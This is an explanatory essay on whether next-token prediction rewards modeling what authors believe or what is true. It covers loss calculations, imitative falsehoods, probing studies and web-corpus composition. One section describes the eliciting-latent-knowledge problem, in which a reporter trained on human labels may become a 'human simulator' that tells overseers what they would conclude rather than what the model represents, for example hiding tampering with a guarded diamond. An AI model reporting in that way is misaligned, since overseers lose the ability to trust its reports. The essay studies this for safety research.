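# Whether next-token prediction rewards modeling authors' beliefs or modeling the world

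## Next-token prediction, and how belief and fact come apart

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin their training by predicting existing text. People wrote most of that text, and most of it records what they believed, which is sometimes false. A model that predicts such text well must have learned something about the world, which is what people mostly write about, and something about the writers, who choose the words. How much of each it needs, and whether the balance shifts as prediction improves, are questions in machine learning theory. The answers matter to anyone who hopes to learn facts from a model's internal workings, because those workings may reflect what people believe rather than what is true.

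*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The unit is actually the token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

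The idea goes back to a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950. One player picks a passage, and the other guesses it piece by piece, hearing the right answer after every miss. Next-token prediction is this game played by a language model over billions of tokens. After each guess, the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Developers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. To make an assistant, they then train the base model on instructions, human preferences and problems with checkable answers.

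The score in the game is the prediction loss, which Jurafsky and Martin define as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. A token that the model gave probability 1/2 has a loss of one bit, and a token that it gave probability 1/4 has a loss of two. For the model above, the loss on the token after "So long and thanks for" is 1.18 bits if that token is "all" and 3.64 bits if it is "that".

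Here is a whole sentence, "Bats are blind.", with invented probabilities that keep the arithmetic simple.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Bats | 1/4,096 | 12 |
| are | 1/4 | 2 |
| blind | 1/16 | 4 |
| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The total is 19 bits over four tokens, or 4.75 bits per token. Most of those bits come from the first word, because there is no earlier text to help predict it. The sentence is false, since bats can see, but the calculation doesn't take that into account. A second model that gave "blind" a probability of 1/4 would save two bits, whether it understood zoology poorly or knew very well what people say about bats.

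### Why the loss is lowest at the true frequencies

Suppose a collection of text contains the question "Are bats blind?" a thousand times, followed by "Yes" in 750 cases and by "No" in 250, with nothing in the surrounding text to tell the cases apart. A model gives "Yes" the probability p and "No" the rest. Its average loss on the answer is

L(p) = −0.75 log₂ p − 0.25 log₂(1 − p).

The curve is bowl-shaped, with its minimum where 0.75/p equals 0.25/(1 − p), which is at p = 0.75. The model's average loss there is 0.81 bits. The average loss is 1 bit for an even split between the answers and 1.14 bits for an overconfident 0.95 on "Yes". For a model that puts 0.9 on "No", the correct answer, it is 2.53 bits, about three times the minimum.

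The same holds for any number of possible tokens. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the average loss is a constant plus a penalty for the mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the data, so lowering the loss means matching the data. An ideal predictor's probabilities equal the true conditional frequencies of text given its context. If the question about bats appears in a zoology textbook, "No" follows far more often, so the ideal predictor gives it a higher probability there than on a page of folk sayings. Such a predictor has no single answer about bats, and how many bits it gains from representing the truth about them is a separate calculation.

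This property belongs to base models. A model is calibrated when its confidence in an answer matches how often that answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that ordinary pretraining produces calibration and that later reinforcement learning can break it. An assistant's confident "No" about bats may therefore come more from its later training than from the statistics of text.

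No real model is an ideal predictor, so models can produce falsehoods in two different ways. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that a well-trained base model will make errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their standard example is birthdays. No pattern connects a person to a date, so if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the text, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of all the birthdays wrong. A model that matched the training distribution perfectly would not make these errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of data.

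Better prediction does not remove false answers that are likely given the training text, because the training objective favors them. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call these answers "imitative falsehoods" in *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. They contrast two mistakes by GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. When asked for 1241 × 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643, which is a failure to learn. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, which is what many people would have written.

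### World, belief and text

Any sentence on a web page involves three distinct things: the state of the world, the author's belief about it, and the text. The model receives only the text. The world shapes what authors believe, partly through what they observe and partly through what they read, and their beliefs and purposes shape what they write. The world and the author's belief are both latent variables, meaning they lie outside the text but help predict it.

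Filling in blanks can teach a model either facts about the world or authors' beliefs. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include blanks for the square root of 4, the name of the woman who wrote *A Room of One's Own*, and the word that follows "The professor said that". The loss treats all three alike, but filling in the first two takes arithmetic and literary history, while filling in the third with "he" takes only familiarity with how people tend to write about professors.

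Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world. The claim that Libras have friendly personalities is false by this strict standard, even though it fits astrology.

Authors' beliefs usually match the facts. When a traveler writes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, she believes it and it is true. A predictor that modeled only geography would give "Paris" the same probability as one that modeled only travelers' beliefs about geography. Much text is like this, and no amount of it can distinguish the two predictors.

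Belief and fact differ when many authors share the same misconception. A parent who warns a child that cracking knuckles leads to arthritis believes it. Knowing the medical facts does not help much in predicting the parent's next word without also knowing that parents say this.

A text can stop matching the world over time even if its author made no mistake. A guidebook from 2015 states that the United Kingdom is a member of the European Union, which its author correctly believed. A reader today who doesn't know when the sentence was written could take it as a description of the present and be wrong.

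Text that misstates the facts does not always reflect its author's beliefs, because some authors know the truth and write something else. For example, a man who knows that his car's gearbox slips advertises the car as running perfectly. The advertisement matches neither the car's condition nor his belief about it, and predicting what he writes requires knowing what sellers want buyers to think.

Some text asserts nothing. A novelist who writes that the vampire waited at the door for an invitation isn't reporting anyone's view of the world, and neither is someone writing a shopping list. A model can go wrong when it draws on such text in a factual setting. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 for a reasonable defense against a suspected vampire in real life, and it recommended inviting them in and then staking them. As a continuation, this answer is faithful to a large body of writing about vampires.

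### Reading out what a model knows

The question has drawn attention mostly because of a worry about oversight. People can check a model's answers only up to the limit of their own knowledge, and beyond it the usual training signals become unreliable. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model that imitates human text may reproduce human errors, and a model that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes good human supervision of superhuman abilities as difficult or impossible to get. Overseers would therefore like to read the answer from the model's internal activations. But representing what people believe helps a model predict human text, so a readout could find that belief instead of the truth, and nobody who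 shared the belief would notice the error. Burns and colleagues find some reassurance in the idea that few features besides truth are logically consistent, though popular opinion may be consistent enough to be mistaken for truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) characterizes the simple notion of truth that researchers have found inside pretrained models as consistency with the majority of the training examples.

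The problem got its standard form from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which sets out the Alignment Research Center's approach to making powerful AI systems safe. Its toy example is the SmartVault, a building whose sensors and machinery guard a diamond. A predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that will follow. People then pick the actions whose predicted footage looks good. But some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere. The natural next step is to train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the predictor's internal computation, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Humans supply the correct answers for simple cases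 they can follow.

But two very different reporters fit those answers. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's own picture of events into human terms. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach by watching the predicted footage. Where the humans are right, the two give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only where the tampering would fool a human, which is the case the reporter was meant to handle. If the human labels contain mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces them.

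Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, have since formalized this worry and proved that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback during training is correct. The theorem does not establish how often such training would produce an honest system, and it does not cover methods that examine the model's internals.

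Something similar happens in real base models. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted models with obvious claims labeled true or false, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. These examples fit "is true" and "sounds true" equally well. The researchers then tested the models on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Within the same pretraining run, models switched back and forth between the two readings while the loss looked stable. This result calls for a little caution, because a model may have stored the fact about Mercury and still have taken the labels to mean "sounds true". But it shows that a steady average loss is compatible with either reading.

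The problem also begins earlier for language models than for the SmartVault. The SmartVault's predictor learned from camera footage, so the human observer matters only when someone trains a reporter. A base model learns from human writing, and people often write what they conclude from the evidence, so representing those conclusions lowers the model's loss from the start of training.

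## What an ideal predictor must represent

The state of the world (W) shapes the author's belief (B), which shapes the text (T), giving the chain W → B → T. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a fuller version, in which beliefs and desires together produce an intention to communicate, which produces the words. The extra steps make no difference to what follows, as long as the world affects the text only through the author's mind.

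### The value of the truth in bits

Information theory has a measure for how much one thing helps to predict another. The entropy H(T) is the lowest average loss that any predictor can reach on the text with nothing else to go on, and H(T | W) is the lowest it can reach when it also has the facts. The difference is the mutual information:

I(W; T) = H(T) − H(T | W).

As *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014) explains, when loss is logarithmic, the benefit of extra information Y to an ideal predictor of X is their mutual information, H(X) − H(X | Y). If the predictor already has other information Z, the benefit is the conditional mutual information, H(X | Z) − H(X | Y, Z).

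If the belief fully determines what the author writes, a predictor given that belief has zero loss, and no fact can lower it further. In symbols, I(W; T | B) = 0. This equation also holds if the belief leaves the wording open, because the wording then depends on the author's taste and vocabulary, not on the facts.

But a predictor has to guess the author's belief from the text so far, C. So the relevant quantity is I(W; T | C), which is above zero whenever the facts help with that guess.

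Take a question with two possible answers, where nothing in the context hints at which is true and 90% of authors get it right. Without the truth, the best a predictor can do is give each answer a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. With the truth, it gives the correct answer 0.9, and its average loss falls to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The truth is worth 0.53 bits per mention. The author's belief would be worth the whole bit.

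Now take a question that people get wrong. Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but suppose that 80% of the authors who compare the two put New York farther north. A predictor that has learned this rate has an average loss of 0.72 bits. Another predictor has the right answer and assumes that authors are 90% right, as they were before. It gives "New York" a probability of only 0.1, and its loss is

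−0.8 log₂ 0.1 − 0.2 log₂ 0.9 = 2.69 bits.

That is far worse than tossing a coin. The fact is correct, but the theory that connects it to the text is at fault.

Some text records data that doesn't depend on what its author believes. A table of coordinates, for example, gives Rome's latitude whatever its publisher thinks. The share of such text varies by subject, but suppose for illustration that it makes up 5% of the mentions and that a predictor can recognize it from its format. On the other 95%, a predictor with the right belief rate gains nothing from also knowing the truth. On the 5%, knowing the truth saves at most 1 bit per mention, which is at most 0.05 bits averaged over all mentions. Using the right belief rate instead of assuming 90% saves 1.97 bits on each of the other mentions, or 1.87 bits averaged over all mentions. The loss rewards modeling both belief and the world, but for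 a popular misconception the reward for modeling belief is much larger.

### Frequent claims and rare ones

Knowing the truth saves the full 0.53 bits in the first example only when the claim is new. Suppose one author has already answered the question, and authors err independently of each other. The predictor can then expect the next author to agree with the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so knowing the truth saves only 0.21 bits. After two earlier answers that agree, it saves 0.03. For a claim with thousands of mentions in the training text, the saving is close to zero, because the predictor can memorize how often each answer occurs, which works equally well for facts and misconceptions.

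But many claims appear in the training data once or never. A predictor can only guess at some of these, such as obscure people's birthdays, but for others it can infer what an author would probably say. For example, Venice is slightly farther north than Halifax, Nova Scotia, and probably few people have written about this pair. To predict what they would write, a model needs some facts about the two cities and a theory of what mistakes people make.

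Suppose that 80% of authors assume that the city with colder winters is farther north, and the other 20% check a map. Suppose also that the winters mislead in a quarter of the pairs that people write about. A predictor that has learned these habits, but has never seen the pair in question, does as well as its facts allow:

| Facts the predictor has | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
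| Latitudes only | 0.72 |
| Winter temperatures only | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.18 |

Winter temperatures help the predictor more than latitudes because most of these authors rely on them. Winter temperatures are also facts about the world, so predicting a mistake can take considerable knowledge of the world, though not necessarily of the fact that people get wrong. Adding latitudes saves a further 0.11 bits because the predictor can then tell on which pairs the authors who guess will disagree with those who check.

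### Separate rates or one shared model

A model has limited capacity, so the storage each kind of knowledge needs also matters. A thousand cities make 499,500 pairs. Storing a belief rate for each pair, to the nearest percentage point, takes about 7 bits per pair, or 3.5 million bits in all. Storing a latitude and a winter temperature for each city, at 10 bits per number, takes 20,000 bits, plus a little for the rule about how people guess. The shared model is about 175 times smaller, and it covers pairs that nobody has mentioned.

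A separate rate still makes sense for a claim that authors answer differently from what the general rule predicts. This may happen with a claim about Rome and New York, for example, if the two cities keep coming up in quizzes. If memorizing the rate saves 1.97 bits per mention, four mentions save more than the 7 bits needed to store it.

The shared model doesn't have to include the truth, however. A predictor could store the winter temperatures alone, in 10,000 bits, and accept the extra 0.11 bits of loss per mention. Storing the latitudes saves bits overall only after about 94,000 mentions, counted over all the pairs, or sooner if they also help predict text about sunsets and flight paths. Real networks don't make this trade-off exactly, since training lowers the loss and does not directly minimize storage. Still, the example shows why compression alone is a weaker argument for modeling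 the truth than it first seems. Compression favors a shared model over a list, but the shared model that takes the fewest bits may be a model of what people think.

Some evidence suggests that networks tend to represent a source as separate parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by five hidden processes. Every token mixed the output of all five, and nothing in the data marked them as separate. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions in the network's activations, while tracking each process separately would take 10. The networks ended up using about 10, even when they had room for many more.

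A predictor can track the parts separately without losing anything only if they stay independent given the tokens. The truth of a claim and the expertise of its author don't stay independent once the claim is on the page. If a page says Venice is north of Halifax, either Venice is north and the author got it right, or it isn't and the author got it wrong, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. When the researchers built dependence between the parts into their data, the networks first learned to track them separately, which gave somewhat higher loss, and added dimensions later. If language models learn the same way, they may for a while treat what is true and who is writing as unrelated.

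### What predictors learn about their source

The calculations so far concern what would help an ideal predictor. They don't establish what is inside a network, because an enormous lookup table could in principle produce the right probabilities.

The cleanest experiments use artificial sources. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on the output of hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each move. Knowing those probabilities is not enough to predict it well. The predictor must also keep working out which state the source is probably in. That running estimate, one probability for each hidden state given the symbols so far, is the posterior. (The researchers call it a belief state, but it has nothing to do with an author's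 beliefs.)

For a source with three states, a linear regression could recover the posterior from the activations. Shuffling the posteriors across inputs removed this relationship. Another source had 36 distinct posteriors, and the activations differed even though many of these posteriors implied the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between activations matched distances between posteriors closely (R² = 0.95) and differences in next-symbol odds much less well (R² = 0.31). So training on the next token can produce representations of information that matters only for later tokens, as the truth of a claim often does in ordinary text.

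The match is not perfect. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained similar networks for much longer. The error in the posterior at first fell along with the loss, but in the longest run it later rose and then began to level off. A finite transformer cannot express the exact posterior for this source.

A hidden Markov model has no beliefs, so these experiments can't separate fact from belief. Andreas built an imaginary encyclopedia that records its authors' beliefs but has no underlying facts. A third of the authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe a different set, and a third believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 unsigned articles lists ten propositions that its author believes. After Andreas trained a small recurrent network on the articles, a linear classifier could identify the author's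 type from the network's activations at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When the network was started from the average activations for the first type of author, it produced that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect such a model, as a whole, to believe any proposition; it has only the beliefs of whichever author it is modeling. This must be right for the imaginary encyclopedia, since nothing makes either set of propositions true. But real authors share a world, so their observations agree in ways that their independent mistakes do not, and a predictor can exploit that agreement.

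*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general theorem. It assumes that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token. Under the paper's assumptions, a language model's activations are approximately a linear transformation of log p(c | x), the log-probability of each combination of concepts c given the context x. This would explain why simple linear methods so often find concepts inside language models.

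The assumptions are substantial:

- The concepts take discrete values, and given the concepts, the context and the next token are independent.
- The model has enough data and capacity to match the true probabilities.
- The possible next tokens are varied enough, but differ only slightly in what they imply about the concepts.
- The text almost determines the concepts behind it.

The researchers tested a consequence of the theorem on Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models, using 27 pairs of inputs. The two inputs in each pair differed in one two-valued concept. As predicted, the difference between their activations had roughly the same direction that a classifier learned for that concept, and did not match the directions learned for the other concepts.

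The theorem does not specify whether the concepts are facts or beliefs, but its assumptions fit beliefs better. An author's text usually reveals what the author thinks. If nearly everyone makes the same mistake about something, the text almost determines what the author believes but not what is true.

Logical relations between sentences are easier to recover than facts. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, begin with a very simple kind of speaker, who picks sentences at random from those the speaker believes. Someone who has just said "John has two cats" is then as likely to go on to "John has a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who believes the first also believes the second. In the other direction this fails, since some people who believe that John has a cat think he has only one. So sentence x entails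 sentence y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y. The researchers prove a similar rule for speakers who try to be informative and brief.

Their speakers only need to believe what they say. If everyone thought that Rome was south of New York, the rule would work just as well. It would correctly show that this claim entails that New York is north of Rome, but not that the claim is false. Another theorem in the paper covers any relation of meaning, provided that for any two candidate interpretations, some text has a different probability under each. The same condition applies to facts. If two possible worlds would have led people to write the same things equally often, no text predictor can tell them apart, and doing so would not lower its loss.

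Rare sentences are a practical obstacle here too. The researchers estimate that applying the rule to four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would require about 10¹⁰ sentences of text, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, so a model has to generalize to apply the rule to sentences of that length.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the rule for informative speakers on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. On broad collections of sentence pairs, the rule detected entailment better than chance, but only when its direction was reversed. The theory assumes that speakers avoid saying what already follows from their earlier words, whereas real authors often do so, for example to explain or to sum up. In the paper's samples, at least one sentence in a thousand or so followed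 from the five before it. The paper estimates that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce at most about one in 100,000. The models' probabilities therefore contained information about entailment, but the rule got the direction wrong because it relied on a mistaken theory of how people write. Inferring facts from a model's probabilities by assuming that authors are mostly right will lead to the same kind of mistake about Rome and New York.

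### Whether text alone is enough

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning. They define form as the observable marks or sounds of language, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. In their best-known thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and, without ever seeing the islands, learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. The octopus manages small talk well, but when the other islander is chased by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it does not know what sticks or bears are.

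Bender and Koller warn against confusing what a speaker intends with what is true, since speakers may be mistaken or lying. Refuting them would therefore not show that models represent facts. If they are right, though, a model could not even represent what an author believes about Rome.

They also give two narrower tests, which other researchers have since examined. In the first, a model trained only on Java code has to run a program. Bender and Koller concede that published code contains unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return, but reply that someone would have to equip the learner to interpret them. This reply is weak for next-token prediction. In a line such as `assert add(2, 3) == 5`, the model has to predict the 5, and it has a lower loss on that token if it can do the addition, whether or not anyone has explained what an assertion is.

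Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that assertions are not always enough to learn which expressions are equivalent. A finite number of assertions is enough if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, but the task can become impossible if values depend on context. In their counterexample, programs check whether various numbers are smaller than M, whose value the code never states. If every number tried so far is smaller, M may be infinite or just very large, and no finite number of checks can settle which. This result limits exact recovery, but a model that is wrong about M only for numbers that never occur in any text can still predict text equally well.

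In the second test, a model gets English text and a large set of photos, with nothing connecting the two, and has to answer questions about a photo. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, came close to trying this. In both text and images, cats resemble dogs more than airplanes. The researchers used only such similarities to match categories between 33 vision models and 27 language models, with no paired examples, and did better than chance on many problems. Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of categories, and they developed a method to select sets that were likely to work. Even in networks with random weights, the similarities agree better when categories are paired correctly, so training doesn't account for the whole effect. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that text has no information about what words refer to. *The Representational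 Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) counts similar results as evidence against the octopus argument.

Similarly, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), people born blind learn from language what animals look like, and their knowledge mostly matches that of sighted people, except about color. Unlike the octopus, though, they have other senses and other people to talk to. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) attributes the error to the word "form". A model trained on random marks would learn nothing about the world, but people produced a language model's training text by using words to talk about things, and that use shaped which words occur together.

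The argument still establishes a limit on how much a text can reveal. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, prove an upper bound on how often even a perfect learner with unlimited data can recover a speaker's intended meaning from the words alone. For example, a builder who shouts "Slab!" may want someone to bring him one, but only the situation makes that clear. The bound is lower when the situation adds more to the words. The limit is less severe for a model reading a long document, because the earlier text supplies part of the situation. An ideal predictor doesn't need to represent anything the text never reveals, whether about the builder's wishes or about the slab, because representing it cannot lower the prediction loss.

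## How much web text depends on whether its claims are true

The Rome and New York example assumed that recorded data make up 5% of the mentions. The actual share depends mainly on the web, because web pages supply most of the text current models learn from.

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of text into 24 formats. The text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with junk and duplicates removed. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the tokens, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0% and comment sections 8.3%. The formats people might think of first as sources of knowledge are much smaller. Encyclopedia-style articles make up 3.6%, academic writing 2.7%, and structured data, such as tables and datasheets, 2.1%. Creative writing makes up 1.9%.

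The researchers used Llama-3.1-405B, a large language model from Meta, to label about 100,000 pages by format. They gave the model each page's URL and text, and it picked the format that best matched the page's style, purpose and origin. They then trained a much smaller model to imitate those choices and used it to label the whole corpus.

The large model was at least 75% confident about 79% of the test pages. On those pages, the small model chose the same format 91.8% of the time overall, and 80.5% of the time for the format it handled worst. These figures measure agreement with the large model and leave out the fifth of pages that were hardest to label. Labeling errors therefore make the small shares less certain than the large ones. If the classifier mistook 1% of the corpus for creative writing, it would inflate that format's share by more than half.

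People also find it hard to tell the categories apart. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used the same 24 formats in a much larger corpus. Six people labeled 1,150 pages by subject, format, depth of reasoning and education level. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.38 to 0.54 on a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each of the six agreed more with two large language models than with the other people.

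*DoTA-RAG* (Ruangtanusak, Rungseesiripak et al., 2025) ran the same classifier on 15 million documents from FineWeb, another cleaned collection of web pages, and counted documents instead of tokens. News articles were the most common at 17.4%, followed by personal blogs at 15.6% and product pages at 14.9%. These are also the three largest formats by tokens, in a different order. Part of the difference may come from the counting, since a long blog post and a short news item each count as one document. The token shares matter more here because prediction loss is an average over tokens.

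### From formats to truth

A page's format roughly indicates how its wording depends on the truth. The facts may determine the wording directly, as in a table of latitudes, or influence it through the author's beliefs or a seller's motives. They hardly affect the wording of a short story.

The grouping below is a judgment from Wettig and colleagues' definitions of the formats, not a measurement.

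| How the wording depends on the truth | Formats | Share of tokens | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | Structured data, technical documentation | 2.7% | 2–5% |
| Through a belief that is usually right | Personal blogs, news articles, comment sections, essays and other nonfiction, encyclopedia-style articles, tutorials, list articles, academic writing, transcripts, user reviews, personal profiles, question-and-answer forums, customer support, FAQs | 67.3% | 27–73% |
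| Through a motive to sell or persuade | Product pages, organizations' announcements and self-descriptions, spam and ads | 18.8% | 14–25% |
| Hardly at all | Content listings, creative writing, truncated pages, legal notices | 11.3% | 11–43% |

The ranges come from moving the doubtful formats between categories. Academic writing could count as direct, because much of it reports measurements. Reviews, list articles and personal profiles often promote something, while many announcements from organizations are accurate.

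Most of the uncertainty comes from blogs and comment sections, which together make up 31.2% of the tokens. Wettig and colleagues define a personal blog as typically relating personal experiences and opinions. A blogger's train to Lisbon may really have been late, but if no other text mentions the delay, no knowledge of the world would let a model predict it. If most blog text is like this, it belongs in the last group.

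The 5% in the earlier example is therefore at the top of the range for recorded data. The true share may be somewhat higher, because each page gets a single label, so a table inside an encyclopedia article counts as part of the article. Developers also add text from outside the web, especially source code. For example, Hojel and colleagues trained one of their two test models on a mix that was half Python code.

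### Tokens that depend on a fact

Even in a factual sentence, most tokens don't depend on the fact. Someone who states Napoleon's date of birth will probably write "Napoleon was born on" whatever the date was. Knowing the date helps a model predict only "August 15, 1769".

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. They trained models to look up such details in a database instead of memorizing them, so they first had to mark the details in the training text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked a small set of passages, and a smaller model trained on these passages then marked a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. Each marked fact consists of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, and August 15, 1769. The database holds 54.6 million facts, or about one for every 55 tokens.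 If a value takes two to five tokens on average, about 4% to 9% of the tokens depend on a fact of this kind.

The density of values varies a lot within an article. One sentence in the researchers' sample annotations gives Beyoncé's full name and date of birth and calls her "an American singer, songwriter, record producer, and actress". Values make up 9 of its 16 words. Few later sentences in a biography are that dense.

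The estimate also depends on what counts as a fact. *AFCS* (2026) reports 312.7 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles, using a method designed to extract facts from tables and lists as well as sentences. Only 34.9% came from prose, or about 109 million, which is twice as many as Zhao and colleagues found. If their corpus contains that many, 7% to 18% of its tokens depend on a fact. The other 65% of the facts in *AFCS* came from tables, lists and numeric attributes, so a good part of an encyclopedia resembles recorded data even though people compiled it.

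*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports a still finer count. GPT-4o split 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 to 320 characters into 89,300 self-contained statements, about nine per passage. At four characters per token, that is one statement for every three to nine tokens. By this standard, most content words in an encyclopedia help to assert something. But the statements overlap, since each has to repeat its subject. Zhao and colleagues' narrower count is more relevant to prediction because it picks out the words that would change if the fact were different.

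The narrower count allows a rough estimate for the whole web. If 27% to 73% of web tokens are in text that reports beliefs, and 4% to 18% of those depend on a specific fact, that is 1% to 13% of all web tokens. The lower half of this range is more likely, since blogs and comments probably contain fewer names, dates and figures than Wikipedia does.

These tokens make up a larger share of the loss than of the text, because they are hard to guess. If a model has not learned Napoleon's birthday, predicting the day and month adds about 8.5 bits to its loss, while predicting "born" after "Napoleon was" adds very little. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of tokens depend on a fact, and that a model that has not learned these facts has a loss of 6 bits on each of those tokens and 3 bits on every other token. The factual tokens then account for nearly 10% of its loss.

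Zhao and colleagues trained models to look up these details in a database and left the values it returned out of the loss, so the models didn't have to store them. A lookup model with 382 million parameters completed 58.1% of short factual statements correctly with the database and 38.5% without it. An ordinary model trained on the same text got 52.0%, so the lookup model had memorized fewer facts. Yet the lookup models did about as well as ordinary models on five tests of language understanding. Much of what a model learns from text does not seem to require knowing many specific facts.

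### How often the text is wrong

A token that depends on a fact can still be incorrect. Errors are hard to count across a whole corpus because someone has to know the right answers. Semnani and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself.

The researchers drew 700 statements at random from English Wikipedia. An AI agent searched the rest of the encyclopedia for evidence against each one and flagged 44. People confirmed 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. In an example the researchers found in a fact-checking data set, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, received the title of duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia gives 1492 as the year the title was created.

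The agent can miss contradictions, so 3.3% is a lower bound on the share of statements that contradict another. The share that are wrong could be lower, because when two statements conflict, the sampled one may be correct. It could also be higher, because the method can't detect an error that no other article contradicts, such as a misconception shared by all of Wikipedia's editors.

Many of the errors are small. In a larger set of contradictions that the researchers collected from Wikipedia's more important articles, 54.7% were about numbers, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a year. Off-by-one errors therefore made up almost a quarter of all the contradictions. If an author writes 1516 instead of 1515, a predictor that has learned the right year still gets most of the benefit, because the first three digits are correct.

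Errors of this kind also reach the data sets used to test fact checking. Semnani and colleagues found that other passages in Wikipedia contradict 7.3% of the claims marked as supported in one such data set, FEVEROUS. A checker could judge such a claim true or false depending on which article they read.

Most of the web, unlike Wikipedia, has no editors who look for mistakes. Hojel and colleagues labeled all 23.6 billion pages of their corpus for technical correctness, on a five-step scale from "technically flawed" to "exceptionally correct". About 116 million pages dealt with mathematics, and 19.8 million of these passed a filter that required one of the top two correctness labels, some reasoning, and a suitable format. At least a sixth of the mathematics pages were therefore rated highly correct, and some of the rest failed the filter for reasons other than errors.

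These labels are less reliable than the format labels. The model that produced the final labeler's training examples had a kappa of 0.52 on correctness against two stronger models, its lowest score in the 12 categories, compared with 0.85 on format. The final labeler did better on correctness, with 0.72, but agreement between models is weak evidence that the labels are right. A model that rates a page for correctness relies on what it learned from similar pages. It may detect a botched calculation, but if the pages it learned from contain the author's misconception, it will probably rate the page as correct.

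Giving a model sources to check against does not fully solve the problem. Semnani and colleagues also tested automated systems that could search Wikipedia for contradictions. The best one scored 75.1%, meaning it ranked a contradicted statement above a consistent one about three times out of four, compared with half the time for guessing.

### What quality filters change

Developers often filter web text before training on it, which considerably changes the mix of text. Wettig and colleagues examined two widely used filters. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, using a small model trained on a larger model's ratings. The DCLM filter selects text that resembles a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

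| Format | Unfiltered | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
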